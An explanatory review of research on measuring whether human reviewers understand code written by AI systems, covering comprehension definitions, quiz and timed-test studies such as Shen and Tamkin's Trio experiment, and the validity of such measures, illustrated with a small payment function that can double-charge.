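# Measuring whether human reviewers understand code they did not write

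## What it means to understand code, and how it has been measured

Code comprehension is how far a person has correctly inferred what a piece of code does and why, judged against a task they must do with it. Programmers need it to change software and to check changes made by others. In most software teams, the author of a change submits it as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a shared codebase. Automated tests usually run on it, and a reviewer reads it and decides whether to accept it. AI systems now write a good part of these changes. Some of these systems are coding agents, which plan, write, run and revise code over many steps with little human input. The reviewer's approval is recorded, but it does not show whether the reviewer understood the change. Researchers and teachers have tried to measure understanding with quizzes, timed reading tests, planted faults and oral examinations.

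Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, explained why the question of whether reviewers understand code has become pressing. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, because otherwise the change will most likely fail visibly. Spinellis calls this built-in check an objective control gate. It is missing when an AI system writes the change and the change passes the automated tests. The reviewer may then approve the change without having understood the code, or may sincerely but wrongly believe that they understood it.

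Reviewers could always approve a colleague's pull request without reading it, but at least one person had understood the change well enough to make it work, and the reviewer could ask that person about it. There may be no such person when the code is generated.

It is hard to say how often this happens, because most of those who publish figures have something to sell. The software outsourcing firm BairesDev surveyed 705 developers in August 2026, and Inc. Russia reported that the share who use AI to write at least half of their code had risen from 12% to 42% in a year. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* covered a survey by Sonar, a code review company, in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to be correct and fewer than half said that they review it before committing it. The second figure is about whether developers review the code, which is a step before understanding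 it.

Two other surveys asked directly about understanding. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe for a survey sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported that 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Inc. Russia reported that, in the same survey, 82% said that staff still check most or all generated code by hand, but 58% said that people grasp only its general intent, and 11% said that people mainly check whether it runs and passes its tests. In the second survey, TestMu AI, which sells software testing tools, reported that 81% of teams had merged AI-generated code without fully understanding it, according to TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to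 shipping AI-generated code*.

The 81% figure is somewhat doubtful because TechRadar gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the question. The word "fully" also makes the figure hard to interpret, since a developer who skipped one helper function and one who read nothing could both answer yes. Many developers would have answered yes about their colleagues' code ten years ago. The surveys do show that many people in the industry admit to a gap in understanding, but measuring it requires a test based on some account of what there is to understand.

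### Four things to know about ten lines

For most of its history, the research field had no definition of comprehension, so the term meant whatever the tasks in a given experiment measured. *Source Code Comprehension* (Wyrich, 2023) proposed defining it as a person's intentional act of inferring the meaning of source code, and their "degree of accomplishment" in doing so. Understanding therefore comes in degrees, and it also depends on the person's goal. To judge how well someone has understood, a researcher compares the person's mental model of the code with the code itself, given that goal. Someone looking for one bug needs a different mental model from someone who must explain the whole program, and a complete model is not always worth the time it takes to build.

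Wyrich also separates what code does from what it should do and from what its author intended. The difference shows up even in very small programs. Here are ten lines of Python that an online shop might use to take a payment:

```python
def charge_once(order_id, card, amount, receipts, bank):
    if order_id in receipts:
        return receipts[order_id]
    try:
        receipt = bank.charge(card, amount)
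    except TimeoutError:
        log("bank did not answer", order_id)
        return None
    receipts[order_id] = receipt
    return receipt
```

A student a few weeks into a first programming course could say what each line of the function does. It looks up the order number in a table of receipts and, if it finds a receipt, returns it. Otherwise it sends the bank a request to charge the card. If the bank responds in time, the function stores the new receipt and returns it. If not, it writes a note to a log and returns nothing.

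The function as a whole is meant to charge a shopper only once for an order, however many times the program calls it. No single line contains that purpose, but the function's name reveals it. Program comprehension researchers call such clues beacons, and experienced programmers rely on them heavily.

The code only partly shows why its author built it this way. Shoppers sometimes press "Pay" twice, so the function returns the old receipt instead of an error, and the second press leads to a confirmation page rather than a phone call from a worried shopper. After a timeout, the function gives up and leaves the shopper to try again. Either decision could have been made differently, and the ten lines don't include the reasons for them. A reader has to infer those reasons from knowing how shops work, or ask.

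The function can charge a shopper twice when the bank does not answer in time. The bank may have taken the money and only its reply got lost, but the function stores no receipt. The shopper sees no confirmation and presses "Pay" again, so the beacon in the first line is wrong. An ordinary automated test would probably miss this, because programmers usually test such code against a stand-in for the bank, and a simple stand-in raises the timeout without moving any money. A reviewer who has grasped the general intent, like the 58% in the LeadDev survey, would see a function that appears to match its name and passes its tests.

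Wyrich recounts a 1980s study by Littman and colleagues that bears on this last kind of knowledge. It distinguished knowing what the parts of a program do from knowing how they interact when the program runs. Some programmers traced the flow of data through the program systematically, while others read only what the task seemed to require. The systematic readers did better when they had to modify the program. The double charge in `charge_once` is this kind of interaction, between the function, the bank and an impatient shopper, and a reader who takes the lines one at a time will miss it.

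How much of this a person needs to understand depends on their task. Line-level knowledge is enough to reword the log message. But a reviewer approving the function for a shop with real customers needs to understand the failure, and a comprehension test cannot show whether they do unless it includes a question about the timeout.

### Review was about understanding before AI

The classic evidence on what reviewers find hard comes from a Microsoft study done well before code generators. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers while they reviewed code, sorted 570 review comments by type, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Their interview guide had no question about understanding, but interviewees raised it themselves, and no other difficulty came up as clearly. Complaints about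 scheduling and lack of time also turned out to be about understanding, because that was what took the time. Several people said the hardest part was finding out the reason for the change.

In the survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mostly deeper and more specific. They rated finding defects as the purpose of review that demands the most understanding. To understand the code, reviewers read the description, ran the code, sent emails and, in 20% to 40% of cases, walked over to talk to the author. These findings come from one company in 2012, and all the code was written by people. Reviewers of generated code still face the difficulty of understanding unfamiliar code, but they may not have an author they can talk to in person.

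### The four families of measure

*40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) covers 95 experiments from 1979 to 2019 in which people had to understand concrete lines of code. The experiments were typically small, with a median of 34 participants. More than half of the papers used only students, and fewer than a tenth used only professionals. Three of the 95 took code from proprietary industrial projects. Almost every team invented its own tasks, which makes the results hard to compare.

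*A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) lists four basic methods of measuring understanding: researchers ask people for information about the code, ask for their opinion of it, have them edit or repair it, or record how confident they are. Wyrich and colleagues classify confidence as an opinion and separate debugging from maintenance, but their counts fit the same scheme. An experiment can appear in more than one row.

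| Family | What it might ask about `charge_once` | Experiments, of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | The order already has a receipt. How often does the function contact the bank? | 77 |
| Subjective rating | How easy was this function to understand, from 1 to 5? | 27, including confidence |
| Editing or repairing | Change the function so that a lost reply cannot lead to a second charge. | 11 debugging, 8 maintenance |
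| Recorded confidence | How sure are you of your last answer? | 4 |

Questions are the most common measure because they take little effort to ask and can be marked against an answer key. Participants answered comprehension questions in 33 experiments, predicted a program's output in 26, and summarised the code in their own words in 22. But a question can test the wrong thing. Anyone who can count can answer "How many return statements does `charge_once` contain?" (three) without understanding what the function does.

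There is now some evidence on how much the choice of question matters. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) had five experienced engineers rank eight Java methods, each about twenty lines long, from easiest to hardest. The ranking took three rounds, in which the engineers saw one another's anonymous reasons. Then 44 students worked through the same methods without AI tools or web searches, and the researchers computed 14 common measures from their answers, timings and ratings. They compared each measure's order with the experts' order, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The time students took to predict a method's output scored 0.86, while correctness on syntax questions, which are similar to counting return statements, scored −0.37. With only eight methods, the negative sign could be chance, but the result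 doesn't support using such questions to measure difficulty.

Wyrich and colleagues count editing and repair tasks among the less suitable ones, even though they look more like real work, because solving a problem takes more than understanding it. This objection is reasonable. A reviewer may see exactly why `charge_once` can charge twice and still not know the standard fix, which is to send the bank a unique key with each order so that it recognises a repeated request. That reviewer would do badly on a repair task, as if they had missed the fault. Wyrich and colleagues make a similar complaint about the seven experiments that had people recite code from memory, since being able to recite code is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it.

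Only one of the 95 experiments in the mapping study asked participants to decide whether the code was correct, and the count was still one when Arvan and colleagues updated it to March 2026. By then, nine experiments had used the similar task of finding a bug, but participants in that task generally know there is a bug, while a reviewer doesn't know whether there is one.

Confidence is a separate family of measures because of what it adds to the other three. A confidence rating alone is just another opinion. Combined with a right or wrong answer, it distinguishes reviewers who admit they don't know, and will probably ask somebody, from reviewers who are wrong but sure, and will approve the code.

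### Validity and reliability

Every test in these families can be judged on its reliability, which is how far it would give the same person the same result on another occasion, with other items (an item is one scored question or task) or with another grader. A test made of one yes-or-no item has very low reliability because a guesser passes half the time. When answers are free text, the result also depends on the grader. In the study by Arvan and colleagues, pairs of researchers independently marked the students' summaries from 1 to 5. Their agreement was 0.57 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is moderate, even though the researchers had written the marking scheme together.

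Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score in the intended way, here as a measure of understanding or of ability to oversee. A test that asked people to count return statements would be very reliable, because they would get the same mark if they retook it next week and graders would agree. But the mark would be almost no evidence of whether the person should approve the function. Wyrich points out that no one can begin to check validity without defining what is being measured, because the first checks are whether the tasks look like reasonable signs of it and whether they cover all of it. Later checks use data, such as statistics on which items separate strong candidates from weak ones.

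The word "reliability" in the title of the study by Arvan and colleagues is misleading here, because it refers to agreement with the experts' ranking of the code, which is evidence about validity. Their result shows which measures identify difficult methods, but the same measures may not identify the people who understood them. For example, a careful student may be slower than a careless one on all eight methods while both slow down on the same hard ones. Time would then rank the methods correctly but put the students in the wrong order.

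Wyrich reports that the few studies comparing common measures of understanding overwhelmingly found no correlation between them. For example, in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020), a score computed from the structure of code correlated with how long people spent on the code and how hard they rated it, but not with whether they answered correctly. Effort and success differ, so measuring only one may not be enough to infer the other.

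A larger gap is that none of the 95 experiments in the mapping study examined what comprehension leads to. Of these, 67 examined what influences comprehension and 28 examined what correlates with it. It is very plausible that people who understand code better make better decisions about it, but these forty years of experiments did not test that.

### What companies can count without a test

Software companies already hold records that look like evidence of understanding, and it is tempting to use them.

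Reading time is one measure. A very short time can rule out understanding, since nobody takes in two thousand lines in a minute, but a long time doesn't establish it, because a reviewer who spends an hour on a change may be thorough, lost or away from the desk. Reading time was also a weaker sign of how hard the code was than time spent predicting output, reaching only 0.50 in the comparison with the expert ranking, against 0.86. Students also got faster during the session without losing accuracy, so their times partly reflected practice.

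Review comments are another possible measure of understanding. In the Microsoft sample, Bacchelli and Bird classed 29% of comments as code improvements, such as readability or unused code, and 14% as being about defects, mostly small logic errors. Several interviewees said that reviewers comment on formatting because it is easy, and one senior developer had seen people do so while missing security problems in the same change. A reviewer of `charge_once` could leave three sensible comments about variable names without ever thinking about the bank. A lack of comments is also ambiguous, because a reviewer who understood everything and found nothing wrong leaves the same empty record as one who approved the change without reading it.

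The remaining method is to ask people whether they understood the code. Spinellis gives two psychological reasons to distrust their answers. People with little skill at a task tend to overrate themselves, because judging the work takes the same skill as doing it. People also believe they understand mechanisms far better than they do, until someone asks them to explain. The original experiments on the second effect used sewing machines, can openers and photocopiers. Spinellis extends the finding to algorithms and software designs, which is reasonable but is his own extrapolation. He argues that generated code may increase this overconfidence, because it reads plausibly even when it is faulty and people tend to overtrust machines.

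The industry surveys also rely on self-reports, so the same doubt applies to them. They can't identify developers who misunderstood code without noticing. A developer who approved `charge_once` believing, wrongly, that it prevents double charges would honestly tell LeadDev that they had understood it very well.

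## A quiz after programming with an AI assistant

A quiz can reveal misunderstandings of code that developers haven't noticed and so can't report in a survey. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) used a quiz to find out what programmers learn from a task when an AI assistant helps them. They randomly assigned 52 developers to work with an unfamiliar Python library, with or without an assistant. Everyone then took the same quiz without AI, and the developers who had used the assistant scored clearly lower.

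Shen did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Anthropic sells AI coding assistants, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want this result, although the assistant in the trial used a competitor's model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Two small programs in 35 minutes

The library, Trio, is for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a server. Few programmers know Trio, and using it requires understanding some ideas that ordinary Python doesn't. For example, programmers start several jobs inside a "nursery", a block of code that doesn't finish until all of its jobs have.

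After a warm-up in plain Python, the developers had up to 35 minutes to write two programs, first a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and then a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Each task came with starter code and a short explanation of the Trio ideas it needed, and both groups could search the web. Developers in the AI group also had an assistant in a chat panel beside their code. It had access to their code and could produce a complete, correct solution on request.

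All the developers had used Python for more than a year, wrote it at least once a week, had tried AI coding assistants and had never used Trio. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They knew a quiz would follow, but they had little reason to spend time learning Trio, because the instructions were to finish the tasks as fast as they could and everyone received $150 whatever their score.

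### What the quiz asked

Shen and Tamkin started from four kinds of question common in computer science courses: debugging, code reading, code writing and conceptual questions. They dropped code writing because a developer would lose marks for forgetting syntax that is quick to look up. They also expected such low-level knowledge to matter less as AI systems write more code. A person supervising those systems still has to read code, find faults in it and judge whether it uses a library properly.

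The final quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points and covered seven concepts from the two programming tasks. The developers had 25 minutes to complete it, and one remarked afterwards that they could not look back at the code they had written. In one conceptual question, they had to say what happens to a task when another task it started fails with an unhandled error. In a reading question, they had to work out from some code when each job would start and finish. The debugging questions contained faulty code. Shen and Tamkin publicly registered their marking scheme before they ran the experiment, which kept them from adjusting it to suit the results.

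One of the seven concepts was a mistake that beginners in asynchronous programming often make. The developers had to write a function that waits 2.1 seconds and then prints a greeting. Here is a faulty version:

```python
async def delayed_hello():
    trio.sleep(2.1)
    print("Hello World!")
```

The code is missing `await` before `trio.sleep`, so the function prints the greeting without waiting, and Python warns that `sleep` "was never awaited". A developer who makes this mistake while writing the code has to work out what the warning means, but one who pastes in a correct version from the assistant never sees it.

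### Half right against two thirds right

According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. The difference is 17 percentage points, which makes the AI group's average about 25% lower in relative terms. Anthropic also writes that the AI group scored "17% lower", and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) repeats this, although it reads like a relative difference.

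Even a gap of 17 percentage points may be slightly too high. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or 15.4 percentage points, and the text of Anthropic's chart gives the no-AI group's score as about 65% rather than 67%. On either set of figures, the AI group scored roughly a quarter lower than the no-AI group.

The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.738, so the gap was about three quarters of the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen developer from the no-AI group would beat a randomly chosen one from the AI group about 70% of the time. The p-value was 0.010, so a gap this large would be rare if the assistant made no difference. The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence because only 52 people took part. A 95% confidence interval calculated from these figures runs from roughly 1 to 7 points on the 27-point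 quiz.

Chance differences between the groups don't obviously explain the result. Six developers in the no-AI group and three in the AI group got full marks on a short screening test about asynchronous programming, so the no-AI group may have had a slight advantage. But the AI group was faster in the warm-up, and adjusting for warm-up time hardly changed the effect (d = 0.725).

The assistant saved little time. The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.391). Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time on the second. Because the time limit cut those four off, the two-minute difference understates the time saved. The no-AI group still did better on the quiz, even though those four had not finished the work it covered.

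The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, and because the 14 questions were split among three kinds, each kind had only a few questions. Their explanation is still plausible. Both groups read plenty of code during the tasks, but the median developer without AI ran into three errors, while the median developer with AI ran into one. The no-AI group also ran into many more of the errors specific to Trio, such as the missing `await`.

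The implications of this breakdown for code review are unclear. Reviewers start by reading unfamiliar code, and using the assistant seems to have harmed this skill least. But a reviewer who can follow the code and can't tell why it fails offers little protection against errors.

### When people use AI anyway

A remote trial like this one depends on participants following the instruction not to use AI. In the first pilot, with 39 crowd workers, 35% of the no-AI group used it anyway. The platform's logs showed them copying the instructions and pasting in finished code, and some admitted using AI. The researchers gave stricter warnings in the second pilot, with 107 people, but about 25% of the no-AI group still used AI. Participants used it for the quiz as well as the coding.

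That platform offered no screen recording, so Shen and Tamkin moved to another one. In two further pilots of 20 people each, they checked the recordings and found no AI use in the no-AI group or during the quiz. They also recorded screens in the main study and had participants sign a pledge. A screen recording would not catch someone using a phone, but it would show the copying and pasting that spoiled the first two pilots.

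The recordings also showed people scrolling back and forth between questions, because code in one question gave away the answer to another. Test designers call this local item dependence. Shen and Tamkin reduced the problem by splitting the quiz into several pages so that questions on the same page gave no hints about each other. But one participant in the main study didn't realise that the quiz had several parts, ran out of time and left four questions blank, so the researchers had to disqualify them.

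The researchers made two other changes. They cut the number of tasks from five to two, because people with the assistant had finished more tasks in the early pilots and so met more of the concepts in the quiz. This removed most of that advantage. They also added Python syntax hints for the main study, because several people without AI got stuck on ordinary syntax in the fourth pilot and only 60% of that group finished in time. The quiz gap in that pilot was very large (d = 1.7), and the researchers assumed only half of it when they chose the size of the main sample.

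Undetected AI use can bias the result in either direction, depending on who does it and when. If a quarter of the no-AI group secretly used an assistant during the tasks and learned as little as the AI group did, the study would understate the harm. A true gap of 17 percentage points would appear as about 13, because only three quarters of the no-AI group would have worked without AI.

The effect of cheating in the quiz is harder to predict. It would make the gap too large if only the no-AI group cheated, and too small if the AI group cheated more. Some evidence suggests the second case is likelier. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic with or without AI in a supervised room, then take a test without it. Students who had been free to use AI while studying broke the test rules more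 often, by 5.6 percentage points according to the supervisors and 9.6 by their own account. Rule-breakers also scored much higher. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounted for between 17% and 22% of the AI group's measured advantage on that test. If developers behave like these students, any undetected cheating in Shen and Tamkin's quiz would have made the gap look smaller than it was.

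Discarding the people who broke the rules would not fix this. If weaker programmers are the ones who turn to a chatbot, removing them leaves an unusually strong no-AI group and exaggerates the gap. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a related difficulty in its experiments with fraction problems. In the first experiment, the researchers decided whom to exclude partway through, using performance that the AI could already have affected. In the second, with 349 people in the AI group and 318 in the control group, they based exclusions on an easy pretest that everyone took without help.

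### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers in the AI group by what they asked the assistant and how often. They found six patterns, which cover 24 of the 26 people.

| Pattern | What the developers did | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Got code first, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
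| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Delegation | Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Progressive reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over the second task | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

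The twelve people with the patterns in the top three rows averaged about 69%, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. The top half did at least as well as the developers who had no assistant, but this doesn't establish that AI is harmless to people who ask it for explanations.

The trial can't support that conclusion, because Shen and Tamkin randomised who had the assistant, but the developers chose how to use it. A programmer who already roughly understands what is going on can ask a good conceptual question, while one who is lost is more likely to paste in an error message and ask for a fix. The lost programmer would probably have scored badly without an assistant too. The comparison with the no-AI group is also uneven, because it compares the better half of the AI group with the whole no-AI group. The better half of the no-AI group would also have beaten that group's average.

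The groups are also tiny. Engineer's Codex, a software blog, points out that only two people followed the best pattern. The worst pattern is based on only slightly more evidence, since the researchers classed just nine queries in the whole study as debugging. Anthropic says the analysis does not establish that the patterns caused the scores, and Yao (2026) also calls the split descriptive in *When the Scaffold Stays On*.

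Experiments that randomised how people used AI give better evidence on this point. Contractor and Reyes found six that steered learners towards working with the AI instead of having it do the work, for example with a tutor that withholds answers. The steering raised later test scores in four of the six, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. Asking for explanations therefore quite likely helps, but the 86% in the table is very weak evidence of how much.

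Nine developers pasted the assistant's code, nine retyped it and four did some of both. Retyping took longer and brought no noticeable gain on the quiz. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, calculates that the AI users were 25% faster excluding those who mostly retyped, and argues that the trial is therefore poor evidence against a speed-up. This seems right, though it does not affect the quiz result.

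### Knowing a library and understanding a change

Anthropic presents the trial as a test of whether AI made developers less likely to understand the code they had just written, but the quiz measured their knowledge of Trio, which is slightly different. The questions came with their own snippets of code, so a Trio expert could have scored full marks without seeing either task. A developer might also be able to explain every line of their own timer without knowing what Trio does when one job fails, because nothing in the timer fails.

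Reviewers need to know Python to review the payment function `charge_once` properly, because someone who doesn't know what `except TimeoutError` does is unlikely to notice that the function can charge a shopper twice. But a reviewer could get full marks in a quiz on Python's error handling without considering that the bank might have taken the money before the timeout. Treating Shen and Tamkin's quiz as a measure of the ability to oversee AI-written code would require evidence that people with higher scores catch more faults in real changes. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

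The conditions also differed from code review. A reviewer normally has the code in view and can look things up. The developers in the trial had a time limit and used a library they might never need again. One of them wrote that the time limit had changed the balance between building a mental model and making progress on the code. InfoQ (2026) quotes another critic, Tom Smykowski, who argues that the trial shows how AI affects learning new things, not how it affects programmers in general. This is a fair limit on the result, but reviewers often judge code that uses something new to them.

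Asking participants to write Trio code without help would more likely have widened the gap than narrowed it, because the no-AI group had spent more time actively coding. This weakens another criticism, from Engineer's Codex, which argues that leaving out code-writing questions favoured the no-AI group because AI is good at producing code. Nobody could use AI in the quiz.

sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read*, a programmer's review of the study, suggests that developers with one to three years of experience became much faster with AI and lost nothing on the quiz. There were four such developers in the whole trial, so this could easily be noise. The same review complains that the numbers in the table comparing the two groups don't add up. They didn't, and Shen and Tamkin corrected errors in that table within days. Its complaint about transparency is more serious: they did not name the coding platform,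 and they published sample questions instead of the full quiz, so nobody else can repeat the experiment exactly.

### Does the gap last?

The most important objection in sicpers.info's review is that the developers took the quiz minutes after the tasks, so it may have measured short-term recall. A later experiment, reported in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026), partly answers this. Computer science students near the start of their degree wrote three short C programs with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The analysis covered 55 of them. The ChatGPT group wrote better programs, scoring 89% against the web search group's 69%, but scored lower on ten open questions immediately afterwards, with 41% against 53%. When the students answered the same questions 48 hours later, the ChatGPT group scored 39% and the web search group 52%.

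The gap was therefore almost unchanged after two days. Answering the questions once may have helped both groups remember the answers, so the results might have been different if students had first been tested after two days. Some questions were about details of the solutions that students had submitted, which brings this quiz closer to testing whether people understand a particular piece of code. But students answered without seeing their programs, so a low score could also mean that they had forgotten code they understood at the time. Bergh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with beginners learning Python, which found no significant effect of AI on retention, either immediately or a week later.

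Contractor and Reyes found the opposite of Shen and Tamkin's result. Students learning about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the test if they had been allowed to use AI. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference is less certain (p = 0.068). The disagreement can't be due to the model, because both experiments used GPT-4o.

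The instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and every correct answer earned an entry in a cash lottery. Students in both groups used nearly all of their 35 minutes, and most of those who used AI asked it to explain things. Shen and Tamkin's developers were trying to finish quickly. The subject and the kind of test also differed, so it's impossible to say how much the instructions mattered. Still, developers whose company tells them to close as many tickets as possible are probably working under conditions similar to those in Shen and Tamkin's study.

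Goedecke also argues that developers who learn three quarters as much from each task may learn more in the long run if they do many more tasks. To break even, they would have to do a third more tasks in the same time. The AI group was well short of that, averaging 23 minutes against the other group's 25, although the 25% speed-up that Goedecke calculates without the retypers would come close.

Data over several years are scarce and much harder to interpret. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, users whose practice looked more AI-assisted (for instance, because they solved more problems at the first attempt) tended to improve slightly less. This association was not significant among users who also appeared on the rosters of elite contests that ban AI. Yao could not observe AI use directly, and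 the people who relied on AI may have differed in other ways.

All of this evidence concerns either chat assistants or AI use that researchers could only infer. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more, because the user has to do even less, but their trial could not test that prediction. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) examines it with people who had agents build websites, and asks them about the resulting code itself.

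## Timed multiple-choice tests of code reading

Students in Bergh and colleagues' quiz may have forgotten their code. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, avoided this problem by leaving the code on the screen during the quiz. They took away the AI assistant and gave students about half a minute per question. The students did equally well on code they had read with the assistant and code they had read alone. But during the tasks with the assistant, they reacted more slowly to a separate signal, which the researchers took as a sign of greater mental effort.

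### Six pieces of Java

The 20 participants were software engineering students at Colorado State University. Each read six pieces of Java that the researchers had written for the experiment: two of about 30 lines, two of about 45 and two of about 70. For one piece of each length, the students could ask Google's Gemini chatbot anything and could paste in the whole code. They read the other piece without Gemini. Because every student worked both ways, differences in ability between students could not favour either condition. The researchers also varied which piece of each length came with Gemini, in case one was easier than the other.

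Two more students took part, but the researchers excluded one whose session had technical problems and one who never used Gemini when it was available. The second exclusion is debatable because the experiment was about access to AI, and some people with access choose not to use it.

Students had to read the shortest pieces of code for 2.5 to 4 minutes and the longest for 3.5 to 6 minutes. They then lost access to Gemini and had 2, 2.5 or 3 minutes, depending on the length of the code, to answer four multiple-choice questions. These covered maintenance (how to change the code), summarization (what it does as a whole), mental execution (what happens with a given input) and structure (how its parts depend on each other). White and colleagues credit these four kinds to the mapping study by Wyrich and colleagues, but that study's four categories are different. Most of White and colleagues' questions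 would fall into just one of them, the category of giving information about the code.

To measure mental effort, the researchers attached a small motor to each student's shoulder or arm. It vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button on their thumb in response. People respond more slowly when another task takes more of their attention, and researchers have often used this method to study distracted drivers. After each quiz, the students also rated their workload on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire, and the task's difficulty on a single scale.

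### Slower reactions, equal scores

Students reacted 11.2% more slowly in the tasks with Gemini. The difference was 12.7% during reading and 6.9% during the quiz, when they no longer had Gemini. The researchers excluded the moments when students were typing, so the difficulty of typing and pressing a thumb button at the same time doesn't explain the result.

Students averaged almost the same quiz score with Gemini (3.22 out of 4) as without it (3.23). This comparison can't show much, though, because the questions were too easy (a ceiling effect). Students got all four right in 30 of the 60 tasks with Gemini and in 35 of the 60 without. If Gemini helps or harms understanding only when the code is harder, this quiz wouldn't have shown it. White and colleagues accept this, and say that they found no evidence of a benefit but can't rule one out.

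The ratings don't show that the work felt easier with AI, although the study's title suggests it did. Neither workload nor difficulty ratings differed significantly between the conditions (p = 0.180 and p = 0.161). The researchers found that students put in more effort without reporting more, but even this is less certain than it seems. They analysed 8,048 reaction times but only about 120 sets of ratings, so they had a much better chance of detecting a small difference in the reaction times. The students also gave their ratings after a quiz that they always took without AI, and they may have been thinking of the quiz more than the reading.

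White and colleagues think the students worked harder with the chatbot because they had to manage it while also understanding the code, but they accept that greater effort can also reflect closer engagement. The students no longer had the chatbot during the quiz, so the researchers explain the slower reactions there differently. They suggest that reading with AI had left students with a weaker grasp of the code, so the questions took more work. Roughly a quarter of the students said they had let Gemini's explanations replace reading the code. They may have been reading it properly for the first time during the quiz, which would explain both the extra effort and the equal scores.

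### Half a minute per question

White and colleagues set the time limit so that students could not leave the code to Gemini and read it only once the questions appeared. If students did that, all the scores would measure unaided reading, and the experiment could miss a real effect of AI. Hiding the code during the quiz would also have prevented this, but the quiz would then have tested memory.

The time limit allowed an average of 30 seconds per question for the shortest code and 45 for the longest. That is tight compared with other exams. *Identification of parameters for electronic distance examinations* reports that candidates in veterinary exams took 47 to 57 seconds per question on average. *Decreasing the options' number in multiple choice questions* estimates that senior medical students needed about 7 seconds for each answer option. At that rate, four options would take 28 seconds,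 leaving only 2 of the 30 seconds for the question and the code. The options in a code quiz can be shorter than medical ones, and the high scores suggest that most of White and colleagues' students had enough time. But if so, they may also have had time to read 30 lines of Java.

A time limit makes the scores harder to interpret. *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?* distinguishes power tests, in which everyone has time to finish, from speeded tests, in which most people don't finish but the score still depends on correct answers. The tighter the limit on a code quiz, the more the score depends on how fast people read, how fluent they are in the language of the questions and how well they work under time pressure. A reviewer who reads English slowly may understand a function and still lose marks because the four answer options take too long to read.

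Weiner, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students*, cite research showing that some students who need extra time do as well as or better than faster students when they get it. Anxiety may also depend on how the time limit is announced. In *The effects of language proficiency and awareness of time limit*, some participants learned of the limit only when their first test suddenly ended, and they may have been under stress during the second.

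Time pressure changes how people work as well as how much they finish. *Individual Differences in Strategy and the Item-Position Effect in Reasoning Ability Measures* describes an experiment in which a 10-minute limit on a reasoning test made people less likely to work out the answer before looking at the options, while a 20-minute limit did not. People who start from the options can score by ruling out the bad ones, so the quality of the wrong answers matters more under a tight limit. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review, covers an experiment on software purchasing in which people under time pressure focused on higher-level topics and put less effort into details. Reviewers of `charge_once`, the payment function that can charge a shopper twice, need to notice a detail, so someone who would find the fault in ten minutes may well miss it in 30 seconds.

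Researchers who test code comprehension seldom discuss these problems. Wyrich and colleagues collected 376 limitations that researchers reported in their own experiments. Two were about time limits, and none were about how fast participants read.

### Separating speed from understanding

The simplest precaution is to run a pilot without a time limit, record how long careful readers take, and then set a limit that nearly all of them would meet. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, also suggests setting a generous limit, mainly to exclude people who get stuck.

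Researchers can also give a randomly chosen part of the group no time limit. If slow readers catch up when they have more time, the timed scores partly measured speed. In an experiment like White and colleagues', people without a limit could again put off their reading, so the researchers would also need recordings showing when each person looked at the code.

Response times help to interpret individual answers. Someone who takes three seconds to answer a question that takes fifteen to read is almost certainly guessing. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* warns that such guesses can distort estimates of both ability and speed. Response times also help distinguish questions a person never reached from those they got wrong, even if both score zero. *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* points out that a score based only on correct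 answers ignores differences in the pace people choose.

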